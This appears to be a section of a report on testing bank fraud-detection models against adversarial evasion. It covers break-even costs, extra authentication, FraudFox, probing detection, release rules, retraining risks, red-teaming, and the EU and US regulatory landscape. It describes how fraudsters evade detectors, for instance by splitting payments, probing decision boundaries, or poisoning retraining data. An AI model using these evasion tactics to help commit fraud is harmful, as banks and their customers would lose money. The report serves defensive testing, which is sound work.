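A weight of 0.002 gives most of the benefit and lets the genuine payment through. But if the fraudster can pay the same payee repeatedly, the rule in the last row works better than either version of S alone. That rule would also flag a genuine customer who pays €400 to one new payee and €300 to another on the same day. A fixed limit also suits some accounts badly. On an account with a mean of €500, the original detector would pass a payment of up to €967.

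### Whether the model needs to be robust at all

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should change the system around the model before they try to make the model itself robust. They base this on a simple comparison of errors. Let R be the ordinary model's accuracy, a the share of decisions that are attacks, and e the accuracy that a robust model gives up. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

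e = aR

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks occur in 1% of cases, a robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

Fraud detection breaks the assumption about costs. Suppose 0.2% of payments are attacks and the ordinary model has an accuracy of 99.9%. At equal costs, the bank could give up only 0.2 points of accuracy. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes

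e = raR / (1 − a + ra)

If r is 100, the bank could give up nearly 17 points. A missed fraud of €500 could easily cost 100 times as much as a false alarm that takes one short phone call to settle. But some ordinary errors are also missed frauds, so a bank should calculate the cost of each type of error separately instead of relying on accuracy.

Raff and colleagues recognise that costs can differ by orders of magnitude. They name banks as an exception to their advice, because the rewards for attackers are high and attacks are constant. They used their own judgement to estimate how often attacks happen. They reviewed eight publicised attacks and suggested how better system design could have reduced the risk, but they didn't test these suggestions.

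Their argument is still useful for deciding what to try first. They see a robust model as a second line of defence, because a white-box attacker has usually broken into the company's systems already. They also suggest checking a random sample of decisions, which gives an upper bound on how many attacks are getting through.

A bank would need a large sample for this. If investigators checked 3,000 randomly chosen accepted payments and found no evasion, the bank could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.1%. At 400,000 payments a day, there could still be up to 400 evasions a day. By comparison, the Fraud Detection Handbook's real-world data shows only about 300 defrauded cards a day.

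### Extra authentication and less informative declines

Extra authentication requires the payer to prove their identity, for instance by confirming the payment in the bank's app. The bank can use it for payments that look slightly suspicious, but not enough to block. Suppose the original toy detector requires it when z is between −1 and 0. A thief who has only the card details can't pass this check, so the most they can take by paying new payees falls from €1,511 to about €733. The genuine €400 payment still goes through without the check, but a genuine €500 payment would need it.

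Authentication helps only if the attacker can't control it too. Someone who has taken over a customer's phone may be able to confirm payments, in which case the extra check only inconveniences the real customer. Raff and colleagues describe criminals who stole people's photographs and used deepfakes to fool a facial recognition system that approved invoices for a Chinese government tax office, obtaining $77 million. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key.

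Banks can also make declines less informative, for instance by not telling the payer that the amount was too large. But vague messages frustrate honest customers, and the payer can still see whether the payment went through. The learning attack in *FRAUD-RLA* needed only that information to get past a neural network. Vague declines are therefore worth using when they cause little frustration, but a bank shouldn't rely on them.

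### Deciding what to investigate

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to pass and which to send to investigators. The system combines risk scores from several modules and keeps adjusting each one's weight.

Its decision rule compares the expected profit from each choice. Let P be the probability of fraud and V the value of the order. The company earns mV on an honest order and loses dV on a fraudulent one. An investigation costs I, and annoying an honest customer costs f. The system passes the order if

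P < (I + f + mV) / (f + mV + dV)

Suppose the margin m is 10%, the loss d is 90%, an investigation costs €5 and annoying a customer costs €10. An order worth €50 then passes if its probability of fraud is below 33%, but one worth €1,000 passes only if the probability is below about 11%. The rule assumes that the company earns nothing from an honest order after investigating it, so it overstates the cost of investigating when the sale still goes ahead.

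Fraudsters who test the system are likely to end up just below this line, so FraudFox learns more from orders close to it. An order at distance D from the line has the weight

βe^(−αD)

where α and β are adjustable constants. With β at 1 and α at 2, an order on the line counts fully, while one at a distance of 0.5 counts 37% as much. The system can also give more weight to recent orders, so that it gradually forgets old fraud patterns.

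Butler and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two modules, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, whose accuracy swapped partway through. FraudFox recovered, and recovered faster when it forgot old data, while a version with fixed weights continued to do badly. For the live system, their chart shows lower losses with FraudFox than without it but gives no amounts. None of these tests includes an attacker who knows how FraudFox adapts. The method also depends on labels, so it can't learn anything useful from an unreported fraud near the decision boundary.

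### Detecting people who test the system

An attacker who learns from approvals and declines has to make several related attempts, and a bank can look for these. It could count declined attempts from the same device within an hour, and raise an alert when different cards make similar payments with falling amounts. This can catch a fraudster before the model flags any single payment.

Counting attempts at the same shop works less well. If a busy shop handles 1,000 honest payments an hour and 5% are declined, it will have 50 innocent declines every hour. The bank therefore needs to measure false alarms for each way of linking attempts.

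Similar defences for image classifiers compare each query with earlier ones and reject those that look like part of an attack. They worked well against standard attacks but badly against attacks adapted to them. In 2023, Ryan Feng and colleagues redesigned several black-box attacks to evade such defences, and the attacks' success rate rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. Those attackers could make far more attempts than most card thieves can, so probing detection may work better for payments. But a bank shouldn't assume so until it has tested the detection against an attacker who knows about it.

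Retraining also makes the attacker's knowledge outdated. Raff and colleagues suggest even quarterly retraining for this purpose, but a fraudster could use up all their cards long before the model changed. More frequent retraining leaves less time to exploit a weakness, though the Gmail experiments showed its limits.

### Which defence to try first

A bank defending against an outsider with stolen cards should start with limits on the total paid to new payees and extra authentication for unusual payments. The outsider usually has the card details but not the customer's phone, and can't make many attempts. Detecting probing is a sensible next step. The bank can add these defences without retraining the model, then repeat the test to see whether adversarial training is still worth doing.

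Someone who controls a customer's account may also control the phone, so extra authentication is less reliable. The bank should first limit what the attacker can do with a new payee, for instance by treating the payee as new for several days and delaying large payments long enough for the customer to notice. If tests still find profitable sequences of payments, cost-aware trees or Feedzai's method would be the next thing to try, because this attacker can see the customer's normal payments and imitate them.

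Against an insider, access controls and audit logs come first, since they can prevent or reveal a leak. After a suspected leak, the bank should retrain the model and change any thresholds that the insider could have seen. Robust training and exact guarantees matter most against this attacker because they don't depend on secrecy, and neither does a spending limit. With the limit in the toy example, accomplices can send at most €644 a day to new payees from each account without an alert, even if the insider has told them every weight in the model.

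## Placing robustness tests in the security lifecycle

The results of a robustness test apply to one version of a detector, which a bank may replace the next day. The bank therefore has to make testing part of how it designs, approves, updates and retires its models. At each stage, it needs someone to run the test and someone with the authority to act on the result.

### Design and development

At the design stage there is no model to attack, so the fraud team reviews its plans. It writes the threat model with the bank's security staff, then lists who can change each proposed feature, in which direction and at what cost. For the toy detector, this review would have shown that no feature adds up the day's payments. The head of the fraud team should approve the list, because every later test depends on it. A feature that costs a fraudster a few cents to change should stay only if the detector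 is clearly worse without it.

During development, the team runs automated attacks on every candidate model alongside the usual accuracy tests. Demetrio and colleagues want machine learning developers to track versions and test them before release, as software engineers do. An attack has to produce inputs that would work in practice, run with little human effort, and allow fine enough adjustment to find weaknesses in unusual places.

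The tests require a manageable amount of computing. The evolutionary search described earlier needs about 10,000 scores per fraud, or 2 million for 200 frauds. At one millisecond per score, that takes about 33 minutes, plus the time to recompute the features after each change.

A candidate model that fails goes back to its developers. The bank should reserve some of the test frauds and some of the attacks for the validators, because developers who see them all could tune the model to pass.

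### Independent validation

Evtimov and colleagues repeat a principle from computer security, that a system's designers shouldn't be the only people who evaluate it. US bank supervisors call a similar idea "effective challenge". According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the people who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Without that standing, a validator could find a serious weakness and still be unable to delay the release.

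The validators should choose their own attacks, check that the altered payments could be made in practice, and adapt the attacks to any defence. They should also test with full access to the model. Evtimov and colleagues found that designers preferred to rely on keeping their systems secret, and only a test with full access shows what would happen if the details leaked.

Robustness tests must use the version of the model that will run in production. Developers sometimes store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computing time. This can make the model easier to attack, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its 2025 taxonomy of attacks. A bank that converts its model this way should therefore repeat the attacks after the conversion.

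Models from vendors are harder to validate because the bank may not receive the code or training data. Validators can still submit altered payments and study the scores, if the contract allows it. The bank should secure that right before it buys the model.

### A release rule with numbers

The bank should set its release rule before anyone sees the test results. NIST's taxonomy does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application, so each bank has to choose its own limits.

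The table gives an invented example. The live system has the same recall as the one in the earlier results table, and the attacker again gets 20 queries per fraud. Undetected loss is for a typical account over one day. Candidate A is a new model, B is A with adversarial training, and C is A with a €644 daily limit on the total sent to new payees. All use the same alert budget.

| Measure | Required | Live system | A | B | C |
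|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recall (no attack) | at least 58% | 60% | 63% | 57% | 61% |
| Recall under attack | at least 45% | 39% | 41% | 50% | 49% |
| Undetected loss per account | at most €700 | €1,511 | €1,480 | €640 | €644 |

A bank that looked only at clean recall would release A, which under attack is hardly better than the live system. Only C meets all three requirements. Its limit uses some of the alert budget, which lowers clean recall by two points.

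If C weren't available, the bank would have to decide whether to make an exception for B. Let a be the share of frauds in which the fraudster adapts to the detector. The live system catches 60 − 21a percent of all frauds and B catches 57 − 7a percent, so B catches more only if a is above about 21%.

The answer changes if the bank counts money. Suppose an ordinary missed fraud costs €500, while an adaptive fraudster who succeeds takes the full undetected loss. The average losses per attempted fraud are then equal when

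200(1 − a) + 922a = 215(1 − a) + 320a

The left side of the equation represents the live system and the right side represents B. The break-even point is about 2.4%, so B would be worth releasing even if few fraudsters adapted. Real fraudsters will usually take less than the maximum, so the true break-even point is somewhere between 2.4% and 21%.

The rule should also name who can accept an exception. One reasonable arrangement is:

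- The head of fraud operations can accept a shortfall of up to two points in clean recall for 30 days.
- Only the chief risk officer can accept a failure on either attack measure, after reading the validators' opinion. The exception has an expiry date and requires a temporary control, such as a lower payment limit.
- Nobody can accept a missing test, except in an emergency.
- The developers can't approve exceptions for their own model.

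The emergency clause matters because keeping the live system is also a risk. In the example, the live system fails two of the three requirements. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve recognises that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validation is complete, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

A small test can't support such precise limits. If C's measured recall under attack is 49% on 200 frauds, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 56%, so it may fall below the required 45%. With 2,000 frauds, the range narrows to between 47% and 51%, which is clearly above the requirement.

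### Monitoring and retraining

After release, the fraud operations team watches for signs that the test results no longer hold. It can track confirmed frauds that scored just below the threshold, series of similar declined payments, and the results of random checks. It can also send a few altered test payments through the live system to check that it responds as the test copy did. The bank should decide in advance what triggers a new test, such as near-threshold frauds doubling within a week.

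Retraining needs its own robustness test because it can unintentionally remove a defence. Suppose the bank adds S, the day's total payments, to the toy detector with the weight of 0.002 tried earlier, which cuts the undetected loss to €638. Fraudsters then stop splitting their payments because it no longer works. The recent training data then contain few split frauds, so S looks less useful and retraining lowers its weight to 0.0005, which raises the undetected loss to about €1,108. Clean recall may not fall, since the frauds in the new test data don't involve splitting either.

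The bank can reduce this risk by keeping old attacks in the training data, or by putting the most important limits into rules that retraining can't change. It should also keep a collection of attacks to run against every new version of the detector. These stored attacks are only a quick check, because retraining can make an old attack fail even when a new search can still find one that works.

A bank that retrains daily could run the stored attacks and a short search for new ones each night, and keep the previous day's model if the new model fails. The validators could run a full test every month and after any change to the features, threshold or rules.

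Retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the model. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* describes this problem in detectors that protect industrial equipment. Operators retrain these detectors on recent readings to keep up with normal changes in the plant, and an attacker can feed in false readings so that a later attack looks ordinary. The equivalent in payments would be a series of small frauds that nobody disputes. Developers should check new training data for unusual groups of payments before retraining.

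### Incidents and retirement

When the bank finds that someone is evading its detector, retraining may be too slow. Evtimov and colleagues saw weaknesses persist for long periods because other software depended on a model's outputs following a certain distribution. Some teams had to keep the old version of a model running until the new one had processed enough data. A bank has the same problem if its rules use the detector's score. A rule that declines payments scoring above 0.8 will decline more of them if the new model gives every payment a higher score.

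They found it more practical to leave the model unchanged and surround it with separate defences, which engineers can update quickly. In a bank, fraud operations could add a temporary limit within hours. Testers would then reproduce the attack on a copy of the exact version that failed, and try to get around the temporary limit too. They can reproduce the attack only if the bank has saved each version of the model with its feature code, rules and thresholds. The incident should stay open until a new test passes, and the attack should join the permanent collection.

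Evtimov and colleagues also propose a shared database of failures, similar to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. This would help banks learn from one another, but a public version could also help fraudsters, so restricting access to banks seems more sensible.

Retired models can help attackers because they often resemble their successors. Before the bank retires a model, testers can build attacks on it and measure how many also work on the new one. If many do, an attacker with a copy of the old model could use it to develop attacks on the new one, so the bank should protect or delete its copies. The bank should also check whether the old model remains as a backup, in which case it still needs testing.

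### How a red-team exercise differs

In a red-team exercise, people act as criminals and pursue a goal by any route the rules allow. For a bank, the goal might be to move €10,000 out of a test customer's account. The team could alter payments to evade the fraud detector, but might do better by persuading a call-centre employee to register a new phone.

Fraudsters attack these other parts of the process too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a US case in which prosecutors said a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition check as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud. Testing a transaction model would not reveal that weakness.

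A red team can't make enough attempts to measure an evasion rate. If ten attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. An automated test can run thousands of attempts on a copy of the detector and repeat them after every change. The red team finds out whether the bank's staff notice an attack and respond in time, so a bank needs both kinds of test.

### Binding law in the European Union

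The EU's AI Act mentions evasion, but its requirement probably doesn't cover an ordinary payment fraud detector. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article doesn't set a maximum evasion rate or prescribe a particular test.

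Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for those that detect financial fraud. The exception depends on how the system is used, so a bank that also used its fraud score to decide who gets a loan couldn't safely assume that the exception still applied.

The duties for systems in Annex III were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to Annex III systems.

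The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is more directly relevant to banks. It requires financial firms to test the computer systems they depend on. Firms that the authorities select must also carry out threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. This is a red-team exercise on live systems, based on intelligence about real attackers.

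DORA doesn't mention evasion of learned models. Its tests must cover critical or important functions, so payments will often be in scope, but a team could complete the tests without trying to fool the fraud model. A bank that wants evasion tested should ask for it when agreeing the scenarios.

### What bank supervisors expect

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models, known as SR 11-7, which older articles still cite. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The new guidance covers conventional machine learning but not generative AI or AI agents. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

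The guidance is not legally binding. The OCC, which supervises US national banks, announced it in *Model Risk Management* (2026). That bulletin states that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following the guidance. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance calls for much of the process described above: testing during development, validation (usually before first use), monitoring, clear responsibilities and checks on vendors' models. Its examples of tests include trying the model on later data, comparing methods and checking data quality, but not attacking the model. A bank could treat evasion as one of the limitations that validation should uncover, although the guidance doesn't make that connection.

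The guidance's definition of a model also excludes rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them. Candidate C's €644 limit, which is why C passes the release rule, is probably one of them. If so, a bank that validated only what the guidance calls a model would leave out the limit, which provides most of C's protection.

*Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, and covers every type of model that informs their business decisions, including vendors' models. One of its five principles is independent validation, but none is specifically about attacks.

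These principles are supervisory expectations, so they carry more weight than a voluntary standard, although they aren't legislation. They remain in force in 2026. The PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* clarified that meeting them isn't a condition for permission to use a capital model, and gave newly approved banks 12 months to comply.

### Standards and reference works

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in December 2025. ETSI (2026) describes it as a set of baseline requirements that follow the life of an AI system. Another ETSI announcement, *A world first*, lists adversarial attacks among the threats the standard addresses.

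The standard's scope includes systems with deep neural networks, so a bank that uses boosted trees should check whether the standard applies. The entry for it from the Estonian standards body EVS, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation, so a bank would normally follow the standard by choice or because a contract requires it.

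NIST's taxonomy is the most explicit of these documents about models similar to fraud detectors. It assigns evasion the identifier NISTAML.022 and gives black-box evasion a separate one. It also mentions published evasion attacks on financial models that use tabular data, and advises testing defences against strong adaptive attacks. It is voluntary and creates no legal standard.

It also says that tests before deployment can close off many routes and make an attack too difficult for some attackers. But most defences come without guarantees, so organisations may need other safeguards as well.

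NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is broader and also voluntary. It organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It lists adversarial examples as a common security concern and recommends that organisations evaluate and document security and resilience, but does not specify which tests to use.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, with case studies. It lists model evasion as a technique, and one case describes how researchers got past a commercial email filter by training a copy of the filter's model. The catalogue sets no requirements, but a bank can use it to check its threat model for missing attacks and to describe findings in terms that security teams elsewhere will recognise.

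### Tools, and how many firms use them

Several of the attacks in earlier sections are available as free software. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library that IBM started, includes PGD, ZOO, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, and works with common tree libraries such as XGBoost. TabularBench provides attacks that follow the rules of tabular datasets.

SecML Malware, the library that Demetrio and colleagues used, combines search methods with changes that keep a program working. It can't test payments, but a bank has to build a similar combination for them. A general library can search for weaknesses, but the bank must specify which payments are possible, how they affect the account's features and what they cost. That will probably take more work than running the attacks. The bank also has to check the library's settings, especially the alert threshold.

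The surveys described earlier don't show how many banks run such tests. They covered securing machine learning in general or outsiders' access to models, and neither focused on banks.

Supervisors are in a better position to find out. The PRA (2025) discussed machine learning with 21 firms in October 2025, but its short notice of the meetings gives no figures on testing. In the US, the OCC said in April 2026 that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. It would be especially useful to ask whether a bank has attacked its fraud detector with feasible payments in the past year, and whether the result has ever delayed a release.
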